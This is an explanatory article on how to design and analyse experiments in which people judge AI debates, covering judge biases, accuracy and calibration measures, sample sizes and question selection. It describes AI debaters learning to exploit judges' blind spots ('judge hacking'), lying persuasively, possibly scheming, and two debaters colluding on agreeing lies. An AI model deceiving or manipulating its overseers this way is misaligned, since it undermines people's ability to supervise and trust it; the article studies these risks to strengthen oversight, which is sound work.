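# Experiments on how people judge AI debates: how to design them and make them match real use

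## What debate asks of a human judge, and why people must be studied

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems to give true and useful answers to questions that people cannot answer reliably by themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for different answers to the same question. A person, the judge, reads the exchange and picks the answer to believe. This decision is the verdict, and the training rewards the debater whose answer the judge picked. A debater is honest if its answer is true and dishonest if its answer is false.

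The debate game rewards debaters only for winning verdicts. If judges mostly side with the truth when both debaters argue as well as they can, training on verdicts pushes the systems towards truth, but if judges side with whoever sounds surer, the systems learn to sound sure. Neither a proof nor a better learning algorithm can establish which of these is closer to how people behave, so researchers have to study people.

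### How a verdict becomes a training signal

One reason to involve people is that it is hard to write down what an AI system ought to do. Amanda Askell, who worked on debate at OpenAI, illustrated this in a 2018 talk with the rule that one should not harm someone needlessly. Most people can tell that pushing someone over during a handshake breaks the rule and that pushing someone out of the path of a car does not, but it is harder to spell out the difference for every case an AI system might encounter.

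Developers therefore collect human judgements about particular cases and train a model on them. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose which of several responses to the same prompt they prefer. The developers use those preferences to train a reward model, which predicts how a person would judge a response that no person has seen. Then they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model saves human time, but the procedure may still need a lot of human data. Askell could not rule out needing millions or tens of millions of short interactions.

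Raters' random errors do little harm because they tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but errors that most raters share do not. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that raters' preferences can depend on a response's length, its persuasiveness or its agreement with their own views. They connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. None of this requires a system that intends to deceive. Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system trained on human answers may have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best.

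### Where direct verdicts fail

Irving and Askell give several reasons why a person may be unable to answer a question correctly. People have biases, and they tend to answer direct questions quickly and intuitively, when developers would like them to deliberate too. People also lack knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice may require knowing both medicine and law, and some questions involve more fields than any one person has mastered. Finally, people have limited time and mental capacity, so nobody can look at a plan for a city's transit system and see whether it is the best one.

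The fourth reason is that what counts as correct may depend on the community, and then the wording of the question matters. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. Asking earlier players how much the second player *should* return might reveal the local norm, while asking how much most players *do* return would not.

Irving and Askell hold that a right answer can still exist in such cases. It is roughly the answer the person would give if their biases were pointed out and they had all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell doubt that the concept is well defined for real people, but it describes what a better method than direct questioning would try to approximate.

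The difficulty grows as AI systems improve. Askell's example is a large fleet of industrial robots whose overall performance no single person could assess. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently evaluate it is called scalable oversight. Debate is one of several proposed solutions.

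### The debate game

Irving and colleagues motivate debate by considering tasks of increasing difficulty. In the easiest case, a person can do the task and the AI system can copy the person. In a harder case, the person cannot do the task but can recognize a good performance, as with a simulated robot's backflip. In a still harder case, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so something has to point it out. But the alleged flaw may not be real, so something has to point out flaws in the alleged flaws, and so on. In a debate, two AI systems point out flaws in each other's claims until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to decide.

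Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge then reads the whole exchange and names a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater to maximise its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both appear honest, but warned that without an independent test of honesty, the two could settle on lies that agree with each other.

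The rules let each debater choose its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign a false answer to one side instead, because people playing debaters might otherwise just tell the truth, and because an honest debater who beats every liar shows that honesty is the best strategy.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is so, a dishonest debater loses to a competent opponent, and training steers both sides away from dishonesty. Irving and Askell therefore hypothesize that the best possible play, meaning the argument most convincing to the human judge, results in true and useful answers. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

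Debates can stop once training is over, and users then get the system's first answer to their question. Even during training, people wouldn't judge every debate, because a model trained on human verdicts could judge most of them. Human judges therefore influence the final system through a sample of verdicts, and a user who later gets a bad answer may see no argument against it.

### Why one line of argument can stand for the whole tree

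Suppose a judge asks two debaters where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge thinks Bali sounds warmer and leans that way. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and now Bali looks impossible. The Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the Alaska debater has no answer, the Bali debater wins.

The judge felt able to decide at least twice before the end, first before thinking of the passport and again before learning about the faster service. The debate therefore continues until a debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

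The exchange also left out nearly everything relevant, including heat, cost, jet lag, and the length of the flight. All the possible objections, the replies to them, and the replies to those replies form a branching tree. The full reason for choosing Bali is the entire tree, which is too large for anyone to read. A single path can stand in for the rest because the debaters are skilled. The Alaska debater could have objected that Bali is too hot, but this judge prefers too hot to too cold. It could have said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but it is January. A debater good at foreseeing how such arguments end will play its strongest one, and if that fails, the judge has evidence that the others would have failed as well. Switching destinations doesn't help either, because a debater who answers the case for Bali with "wait, no, Hawaii" has conceded that Alaska was not the best choice.

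If the debaters are poor at predicting which lines of argument will win, they overlook important arguments and the answers get worse. The answers also depend on the judge, and this matters more for experiments. The strongest line is the one that works best on that particular judge. If the judge has a blind spot, a skilled debater's best line may exploit it, and the debate then shows only what that judge can be persuaded to believe.

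Irving and colleagues formalize the argument by analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They replace the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length) and outputs 1 for true and 0 for false. If H answers a question q unaided, it can settle the problems in the class P. If a debater may supply a supporting statement x, the answer is yes when some x gives H(q, x) = 1. This setup can settle the problems in NP, the class whose solutions are easy to check. With an opponent, the answer is yes when some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y. Each further turn adds another "some" or "every" to the condition. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class solvable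 with a polynomial amount of memory.

In their example, one debater states how many primes there are up to some large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and this repeats until the two disagree about a single number, which the judge checks. For a range of a million numbers, this takes about twenty rounds, and the judge does only simple arithmetic and one primality test.

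Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. The theorem also assumes a judge who is chosen to suit each problem and never errs, and no experimenter can assume this of human judges.

### What could go wrong with the judge

Irving and colleagues first worry about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. A dishonest debater might open with a falsehood that the judge believes. The honest debater's refutation may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Because the debate follows only one line of argument, the honest debater may not get a second chance to refute the falsehood.

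Judges may also not understand the point in dispute. In a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, the debaters might narrow their disagreement to one inference about "forgetful functors", and the judge would have to check its logic without knowing what the words mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this and do not claim that people can do it. Many real questions also require weighing several pieces of evidence together, which is awkward in a procedure that narrows to a single point.

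Judges must also follow an unnatural rule. To keep debates short, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's arguments. If one side makes an emotionally powerful point and a weaker one, and the other side shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge is supposed to hold that against the first side. But the judge may well be tempted to keep believing the powerful point.

A debate can fail harmlessly by leaving the question unsettled, but it is dangerous if the judge confidently picks the false answer. Debaters may therefore argue that a question is too hard to settle, and judges can reward them when they justify this.

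### Debate as an amplifier

Irving and Askell describe debate as amplifying whatever the judge brings to it. If a judge is biased but willing to adjust when someone exposes the bias, an honest debater can expose it, and the verdict will be better than the judge's unaided opinion. If a judge can check facts but does not know where to look, an honest debater can point to the right place. But if a judge welcomes statements that reinforce a prejudice and will not listen to reasons why the evidence is bad, the winning strategy is to reinforce that prejudice, and debaters will learn to do so in training.

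If this picture is right, debate should help judges above some threshold of ability reach better answers than they could alone, but worsen the faults of judges below it. In her talk, Askell described the threshold as a level of "rationality and goodness", so it covers moral character as well as reasoning.

Askell called the idea speculative, and in the 2019 paper both authors describe it as only intuition and don't claim to know which side of the threshold people are on. They name two ways the idea could fail: the region between clear success and clear failure could be very large, or the threshold could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall short on many of them. The second is the bigger problem for experiment designers, because it would mean that whether people are good enough judges has no single answer, and that success with one kind of question could be weak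 evidence about another.

### Seven questions about judges

Irving and Askell turned this uncertainty into a research programme with seven questions, which in plain words are these:

1. How well do people judge debates with no selection and no training?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones, preferably without already knowing the right answers?
3. Does someone who judges well in one subject also judge well in others?
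4. Can people learn to judge better, and what kind of training works best?
5. Which types of question, and which ways of wording them, do people handle well?
6. Would limits on what debaters may say, such as allowing only calm factual statements, make debates easier to judge?
7. Do several judges do better than one, whether they vote, talk the matter over or review each other's reasoning?

The first question is hard to answer because an experimenter can pick the judge at random but not the debaters, who in real training adapt to whatever the judge rewards. The third matters a great deal because debate is intended for questions where no independent source of truth exists. Researchers can test judges only on questions whose answers they know, and must then trust that the judges' skill carries over to the questions debate is meant for.

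### What has changed since 2019

In 2019 researchers could not test these questions with AI debaters, because AI systems could not argue in natural language. The one machine experiment that Irving and colleagues ran used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs claimed different digits and revealed six pixels between them to an image classifier acting as judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and the honest side won 88.9% of the debates. The result was encouraging for the debate game, but the experiment did not test how people judge. Irving and Askell therefore proposed human-only debate, in which people play the AI debaters as well as the judge.

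AI systems can now act as the debaters themselves. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known technologies. Human judges were correct 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. More than two in five of their verdicts were still wrong, even though they had only two answers to choose from.

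Better debaters also let researchers test the judge's weaknesses directly. Liu and colleagues generated AI debates about detective stories and rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for instance by adding jargon, padding or logical fallacies. They did this both for the side accusing the culprit and for the side accusing an innocent suspect. Among 369 participants, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). This shows that an opponent's rebuttal does not fully neutralise such tricks. It does not estimate how much bias distorts an ordinary debate, because the researchers had first screened the rewritten debates on AI models and kept only those that swayed at least one. Training a debater on human verdicts rewards it for finding such tricks unprompted, a failure that researchers call judge hacking.

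Irving still sees human error as the weak point. In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) observes that UK AISI, in its outline of a safety argument for debate, and Anthropic, in its research agenda, both single out systematic human error. UK AISI lists open problems inspired by the 2019 paper and still recommends human participants for procedures that language models cannot yet carry out. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal, Irving and colleagues find human judgements at every stage of alignment training, from curating data to overseeing systems at work, and call their cognitive and social properties "strikingly under-examined".

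## Deciding what to measure and how many verdicts are needed

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell reduce the problem to one experimental question, which is whether debaters facing a particular judge on a particular task do best by being honest. The best strategy is hard to identify. An experimenter who uses whatever debaters are available may find that honesty wins, even though more practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully. Experimenters can reduce this risk by training the debaters, having them practise against each other and keeping those who win most often, but there may still be a better lie that nobody has tried.

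Experiments usually report the percentage of verdicts that were correct, which is easier to obtain but does not by itself answer Irving and Askell's question. At least four quantities are involved, and a debate procedure can do well on three of them and fail on another.

### Four quantities that look like one

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the answer the experimenters know to be correct. An accuracy of 80% is a poor result if the same judges would have scored 85% without a debate. Experimenters therefore also calculate the gain, which is accuracy with debate minus accuracy in a comparison condition. A large gain can mean that debate works well or that the comparison condition was weak.

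The honest debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks the honest side. If every debate has one honest and one dishonest debater and the judge must choose between them, this equals judge accuracy. When the honest debater is much more skilled than its opponent, it may win nearly every time, which reveals little about debates between equals. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, therefore measured accuracy only in debates between copies of the same language model, and measured win rates separately in a tournament among 20 different AI debaters. They also had debaters swap sides, because some answers are easier to defend than others. Developers can compute a debater's overall win rate, across all the answers it defends, without knowing which answers are correct, so they can use it for training.

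Judge accuracy against the best dishonest strategy comes closest to what Irving and Askell asked about. Suppose dishonest debaters have five ways of misleading a judge, who catches each of four 90% of the time and the fifth only 30% of the time. If debaters pick a strategy at random, accuracy is 78%. But training on verdicts rewards debaters for finding the fifth strategy, and once they use it every time, accuracy falls to 30%, which is worse than chance.

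The average can look even better if the successful strategy is rare. If untrained debaters find it in one debate out of fifty, accuracy is 88.8%, which an experiment of ordinary size could not distinguish from 90%. An experiment with 400 verdicts would contain about eight such debates, and the experimenter would probably attribute the errors in them to inattentive judges.

Honest debaters can learn too. If a(h, d) is the judge's accuracy when the honest debater uses strategy h and the dishonest one uses strategy d, an ordinary experiment estimates the average of a(h, d) over the strategies its debaters happened to use. The worst case for a given h is the minimum of a(h, d) over all d, and the honest side will look for the h with the highest minimum. In the example, the 30% might rise if honest debaters found a good reply to the fifth strategy. Both sides therefore need time to adapt before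 a low figure counts against debate.

Confirming that a known trick works takes few verdicts. If judges catch it 30% of the time, about 47 independent verdicts give an 80% chance of showing that they do worse than a coin toss. Finding a trick that works is much harder. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which members of a university debate team argued about short stories that the judge had not read. The paper acknowledges that there may be strong dishonest strategies that its debaters failed to find or gave up on too early. Reading the transcripts doesn't show whether such strategies exist, because the reader would have to invent the missing strategy and then guess whether it would have fooled the judge.

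One partial substitute is to make the debaters more persuasive in steps and measure accuracy at each one. Khan and colleagues did this with AI systems as judges (LLM judges), and accuracy rose as the debaters improved. Such a rise is encouraging, but it covers only the range of skill that the experimenters could produce, so it would not reveal a trick that appears just beyond that range.

If an experimenter tests several strategies and reports the lowest catch rate, the strategy that produced it needs a second test on new debates. Suppose judges catch each of five strategies 80% of the time, and each strategy gets 20 verdicts. The lowest observed rate will then be around 70% by chance alone.

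All four quantities measure only the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that even when the verdict is correct, the debaters can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. A debater could win honestly while using those choices to influence what the judge believes about other matters. To detect this, an experimenter has to measure something besides the verdict, such as what judges believe afterwards about related questions.

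### What each comparison rules out

In direct answering, the judge sees the question and the possible answers, with no debate or adviser. This condition controls for what judges already know or can guess. How hard it is to beat depends on the knowledge gap, which is what the debaters know or can work out but the judge cannot. In a hidden-text experiment, the debaters can read a text that the judge sees only in quoted pieces, so direct answering is close to guesswork. Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities before each debate, and in 91% of debates the judge put both answers between 45% and 55%. Almost any procedure that gives the judge some of the text should do better than direct answering.

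When the judge can see everything the debaters see, answering directly can work about as well as judging a debate, or better. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two methods using LLM judges on mathematics, logic and general knowledge. The weakest judge did worse with a debate than without one. Two somewhat stronger judges, still weaker than the debaters, gained little or nothing from debate.

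The comparison also has to use the same questions. Khan and colleagues report 88% accuracy for people judging debates and 60% for people answering directly, but the 60% comes from a later experiment on a different set of 24 questions. The experimenters chose both sets by the same criteria, so the 28-point gain is probably roughly right, but some of it could come from a difference in difficulty.

Another option is to ask each judge for an answer before and after the debate, as Carro and colleagues did. Each judge then serves as their own comparison, so the experiment needs fewer verdicts. But judges who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Comparing them with a smaller group that answers only after the debate would show whether this happens.

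An expert ceiling is the accuracy of judges who have the same information as the debaters. Estimating it keeps experimenters from blaming debate for faults in the questions. Michael and colleagues estimated theirs by asking debaters, after each debate, whether the answer marked correct was right. They counted fully arguable cases as half right and got 92.5%. Their judges' accuracy of 84% was therefore about 8 points below the ceiling, though it was 16 points below 100%.

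Khan and colleagues combine the floor and the ceiling into the "performance gap recovered":

(accuracy with debate − accuracy in direct answering) / (expert accuracy − accuracy in direct answering)

For the strongest LLM judge, accuracy was roughly 76% with debate, against a baseline of 48% and a ceiling of 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap. That share is only as reliable as the estimate of the ceiling. The researchers had no ceiling of their own for human judges, so they used the question set makers' figure of 89%, which they considered a lower bound. Debate closed 97% of the gap for people with that ceiling, but would have closed 70% with a ceiling of 100%.

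In consultancy, a single adviser argues to the judge unopposed. Usually, the experimenter assigns the adviser a true answer half the time and a false one the other half. The judge hears a well-informed speaker in both debate and consultancy, so a difference between the two should come from the opponent. This comparison also requires the judge to get the same amount of material in each. Michael and colleagues allowed the lone adviser twice as much text and twice as many quotations per turn as each debater.

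### Is assigned consultancy too easy to beat?

Michael and colleagues deliberately had the adviser argue for a falsehood half the time, as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which people cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones. This also makes both answers equally likely to be correct, as in a debate, so the judge can't infer anything from which side the adviser takes.

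Kenton and colleagues, who used the same comparison, admit that it is probably weak. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) go further in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, arguing that beating assigned consultancy shows only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They consider this worth knowing, but it doesn't help anyone choose the best of several procedures.

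Assigned consultancy is more informative when accuracy is reported separately for true and false answers. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human advisers with a false answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. With the language model GPT-4 as adviser, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for a false answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for a true one. GPT-4 lied badly, and catching it in a lie gave judges a strong clue, while an honest adviser could never quite dispel their doubts. This difference is not visible in the overall accuracy of 80%, which would change if the adviser lied better.

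The alternative is to let the adviser choose. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, defends this even for AI systems that may be scheming, provided developers train them to give the most convincing answers and justifications they can. If truth is more convincing than falsehood, such an adviser will choose the truth. Khan, replying to Roger, doubts that non-experts can tell truth from falsehood when they hear only one side. A good adviser could argue equally plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational. A judge might accept either argument on its own but would have to compare them after hearing both.

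Accuracy is a misleading measure of this open version. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, the adviser's own choice was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, so a judge who always believed the adviser would have scored 88%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an imaginary procedure, OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the AI system. OpenTrust involves no oversight, but with today's models it would be more accurate than most oversight procedures.

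A more useful measure is how often the judge notices that the adviser has chosen wrongly. Kenton and colleagues found that LLM judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong choices. When an opponent argued back, the judges became much better at rejecting wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. For this analysis, Kenton and colleagues reused consultancies with assigned answers and kept those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly, so the advisers did not actually choose.

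Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used open consultancy as their main comparison and replaced accuracy with macro-F1. For each type of verdict, F1 combines the share of the judge's verdicts that were right with the share of true cases the judge caught. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 for "this answer is correct" and F1 for "this answer is incorrect". If an adviser is right 88% of the time and the judge always agrees, accuracy is 88%, but F1 is about 0.94 for correct answers and zero for incorrect ones, so macro-F1 is only 0.47. On this measure, debate helped in three of the five pairings of debaters and judges tested. This is stronger evidence that an opponent is useful than a win over an adviser forced to lie, although all the judges were LLMs.

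Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues offer a measure that does not depend on how often the adviser lies. They compare the probability the judge gives an adviser's answer when the adviser argues for the true answer with the probability when the same adviser argues for the false one. The "agent score difference" is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. This judge gives the truth an average probability of 0.60 when answers are assigned and 0.75 when the adviser chooses correctly 88% of the time. The agent score difference is 0.29 in both cases, because the incentive to be honest is the same.

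When identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript whichever side you consider, so the measure adds no information beyond the judge's own score, but it adds a good deal in consultancy. In a small demonstration with 100 school mathematics problems and an LLM judge, consultancy rewarded truth less than rewarding agreement with the judge's unaided opinion would have.

For an experiment with people, it seems sensible to use assigned consultancy, report the two halves separately, and add an open condition if the budget allows. The assigned version measures what a dishonest adviser could get away with, which is the safety question. The open version is closer to what a developer would otherwise do.

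### Asking judges how sure they are

A verdict with a probability carries more information than a bare choice. The probability also matters for safety, because a judge who is wrong at 55% confidence does less damage than one who is wrong at 95%. Developers could discard low-confidence verdicts before training on the rest. In one of Khan and colleagues' debate conditions, dropping every verdict below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those.

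The scale judges use to report confidence has to have a definite meaning. Michael and colleagues asked for the probability of each answer, while Carro and colleagues asked for confidence from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"). The confidence scale is easy for participants, but a judge who picks one of two answers with a confidence of 30 can't mean a 30% chance of being right, since the other answer would then be the better pick. The experimenter can compare such ratings with each other but can't score them as probabilities.

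Judges are calibrated if they are right about 70% of the time when they say 70%, and likewise at other levels. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, the experimenter sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in its bin. Michael and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.11 for debates between people and 0.17 for consultancies with human advisers. In every condition, judges were overconfident at the top of the scale. In debates between people, they were right 88% of the time when they claimed at least 95% confidence.

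Calibration alone is not enough, because a judge who answers 50% to every question in a balanced set is perfectly calibrated but useless. When a bin contains few verdicts, chance produces a gap between confidence and accuracy even if the judge is calibrated, so small experiments tend to overstate calibration error.

A proper scoring rule awards points so that judges do best, on average, by reporting exactly what they believe, and it rewards calibration and knowledge together. Michael and colleagues used the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge chose to continue the debate. Ignoring that penalty, judges who believe an answer is 70% likely score −0.88 points on average if they report 70%. If they overstate their confidence and report 95%, they average −1.35, because a confident wrong answer loses so many points. Answering 50% always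 scores −1.

The results look worse on this scale than they do as accuracies. Debates between people averaged −0.89. Consultancies with human advisers averaged −1.24, so their judges, who were right 74% of the time, scored worse than if they had said "50%" at the start and stopped there. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for most of the shortfall, but even without it these judges would have done no better than saying "50%", because their confident mistakes cancelled out what they had learned.

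Under the logarithmic rule, a judge who gives the true answer a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty. One remedy is to restrict the scale, as Khan and colleagues did by allowing only 5% to 95%. Another is to use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A judge who gives the wrong answer 95% scores 0.90 and a judge who says 50% scores 0.25, so no single mistake can dominate the average.

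Judges need a reason to care about the scoring rule, whichever one the experimenter picks. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour regardless of score and relied on a leaderboard to motivate them. They also showed each judge the score they would get if either answer were true.

### How many verdicts

Suppose an experimenter expects 60% accuracy in the comparison condition and wants to notice if debate raises it to 70%. Two conventions fix the calculation. A two-sided 5% test means that if the conditions were really equal, the experiment would declare a difference one time in twenty. Power of 80% means that if the gap is really ten points, the experiment will detect it four times in five. The number of independent verdicts needed in each condition is then

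n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / 0.10² ≈ 356

The 0.65 is the average of the two accuracies, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen test and power. The formula divides by the square of the expected gap, so the gap has the largest effect on the number of verdicts needed. Detecting a gap of 20 points (60% against 80%) takes 82 verdicts per condition, while detecting a gap of five points (60% against 65%) takes 1,471.

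Existing experiments with people are often smaller than this. Michael and colleagues found that judges were 84% accurate in 154 debates and 74% accurate in 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Detecting a gap of that size takes about 260 verdicts per condition by the same formula, and their experiment had only about a 50% chance of detecting a true ten-point gap. The result may well be right, but significant results from small experiments tend to overestimate the effect, so anyone planning a replication should assume a smaller gap.

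The formula also assumes that verdicts are independent, but verdicts from the same judge usually aren't. A careful judge tends to be right more often than a careless one, so the tenth verdict from one person adds less information than the first verdict from a new person. If each judge gives m verdicts and the correlation between verdicts from the same judge is r, the required number of verdicts grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten verdicts per judge and r = 0.05, this factor is 1.45, which raises the required number from 356 to about 517.

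A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible. At 60% accuracy, however, it corresponds to judges whose true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 11 points, which is quite believable. The right value for a given experiment has to come from a pilot. With r = 0.05, the trade-off looks like this:

| Verdicts per judge | Factor | Verdicts per condition | Judges per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 356 | 356 |
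| 5 | 1.20 | 428 | 86 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 517 | 52 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 695 | 35 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 1,229 | 25 |

A study needs at least about 18 judges per condition, however many verdicts each one gives. Training a judge is expensive and recruiting one may be too, so the best row in the table depends on what the study spends its money on. Five to twenty verdicts per judge is often a reasonable compromise.

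The table applies when each judge works in only one condition. If every judge works in both, a person's general skill affects both accuracies and largely cancels out of the difference, which can reduce the number of verdicts needed. But judges may carry habits from one condition to the other. For example, someone who has just watched a debater expose a lie may question a lone adviser more suspiciously.

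### Verdicts that share a question

Verdicts on the same question are also correlated. If the honest answer to a question is hard to defend, most judges who get that question will decide it wrongly. In their final test, Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts from 21 people, but on only 47 questions, with four to eight verdicts per question under each procedure. Suppose five judges answer each of 47 questions in one condition, and verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.2. The factor is then 1.8, so the 235 verdicts are equivalent to about 130 independent ones. Hiring more judges for the same 47 questions would soon stop helping.

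Carro and colleagues gave each participant a single debate, which avoided dependence between verdicts from the same person. But their 100 pairs of claims cover only ten topics, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Judges who misunderstand a topic may get several of its claims wrong, so a conclusion about little-known technologies in general rests on ten examples.

If everyone who judges a question reads the same debate transcript, one weak speech by the honest debater can mislead them all. Running several debates per question would let the experimenter estimate how much of the variation in verdicts comes from the debaters.

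Three measures deal with most of this. Experimenters can add new questions rather than collect more verdicts on old ones. They can use the same questions in each condition, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. They can also analyze the results with a statistical model that accounts for differences between both judges and questions, instead of a simple test of two percentages. Michael and colleagues used simple tests, but they acknowledge that their debates were not strictly independent, since some shared a story or even a question, and they ran further checks for this reason. With a p-value of 0.04, though, even a small amount of dependence could have determined whether the result was statistically significant.

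### Fixing the analysis in advance

An experimenter can measure judge accuracy, macro-F1, calibration error and several scores, and can make several comparisons with each. Someone who tries them all and reports only the most impressive result will usually find an apparent effect, which may be due to chance. Researchers can guard against this by preregistering, which means filing a dated plan before collecting data and later reporting the analyses they planned. For a debate experiment, the plan should specify one main quantity and one main comparison, the number of judges and questions, the rules for excluding inattentive judges or faulty questions, and the statistical model.

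The study plan should also state when data collection will stop. A researcher who tests the data up to five times as they come in, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%.

The final analysis needs to exclude pilot data, because the experimenter keeps whichever version happened to do well in the pilots, and those results overstate how well it works. Pilots are for adjusting instructions, trying out debaters and estimating how much judges differ. Khan and colleagues ran seven pilot experiments and used different questions for the final test.

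Experiments should run all conditions at the same time and assign participants to them at random. Michael and colleagues collected data from February to August 2023 but developed the consultancy condition only in June, and the group of debaters changed over those months. Practice or the change in debaters could therefore explain part of the difference between conditions, although they tried to control for this afterwards.

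Irving and Askell expected researchers to want to test many variations of debate and many ways of improving judges. If ten variations all have no effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 40%. Elasky and colleagues handled this problem with Holm's correction. The researcher first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If it is below that threshold, the researcher compares the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than the number of tests, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold. With ten comparisons, the first threshold is 0.005, and detecting a rise from 60% to 70% then takes 605 independent verdicts per condition instead of 356. Most researchers will get more from their budgets if they eliminate weak variations in pilots and test two or three properly.

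### When no difference appears

Michael and colleagues also ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4 arguing. Judges were right in 78% of the debates and 80% of the consultancies, which the researchers describe in their introduction as "no difference". With 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 15 points in favour of consultancy to about 10 points in favour of debate. The data are therefore compatible with an advantage for debate as large as the one they found with human debaters, but also with debate leaving judges substantially less accurate than consultancy does.

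Carro and colleagues, by contrast, write that the benefit of debate "transfers across related subtopics", but their result can't establish whether it does. After a debate on one claim, some judges answered a question about a related claim, and accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, with a p-value of 1.0. (A p-value that high beside an eight-point rise presumably reflects a correction for many tests.) The percentages fit a group of 89 judges, and a rough interval for a group that size runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 22.

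To show that two conditions are practically equal, a researcher must decide beforehand the largest difference that would not matter. In the standard equivalence test, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must fall within that margin. If both conditions have a true accuracy of 60%, a margin of five points either way requires about 1,645 independent verdicts per condition for 80% power. With a margin of ten points, 412 are enough.

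This affects claims that experimenters often make, such as that letting the judge ask questions makes no difference or that three rounds are no better than one. Kenton and colleagues used about five million model calls to look for such effects with LLM judges. Few experiments with people come near 1,645 verdicts per condition, so most of their null results are better read as wide confidence intervals than as evidence that there is no effect.

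## Choosing questions with known answers that the judge cannot already answer

An experimenter can collect many verdicts and still learn little about debate if the judges already knew the answers or if the experimenter doesn't know them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists nine criteria for choosing a task, by which Irving and Askell mean the questions and the information given to the debaters and the judge. Their main worry is an experiment that seems to show debate working when it doesn't, and several of the criteria guard against that.

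### What goes wrong when a criterion is missed

The judge should not already know the answer, and the false answer should be plausible. Otherwise, the honest debater will win even if the judge is bad at evaluating arguments, and researchers will conclude that people judge well.

The complete argument for the true answer should be too long to fit into the debate. Otherwise the debater defending that answer can write out a full proof and ignore the opponent. Judges will do well, and the experimenter will credit the exchange of arguments even though a single speech would have been enough.

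The debates should contain no giveaways, or "tells", such as a liar's tone of voice, lack of eye contact or longer pauses. Honest debaters win in a study with tells, but an AI system may be able to lie without showing any. Showing judges a finished transcript removes some tells but may leave others.

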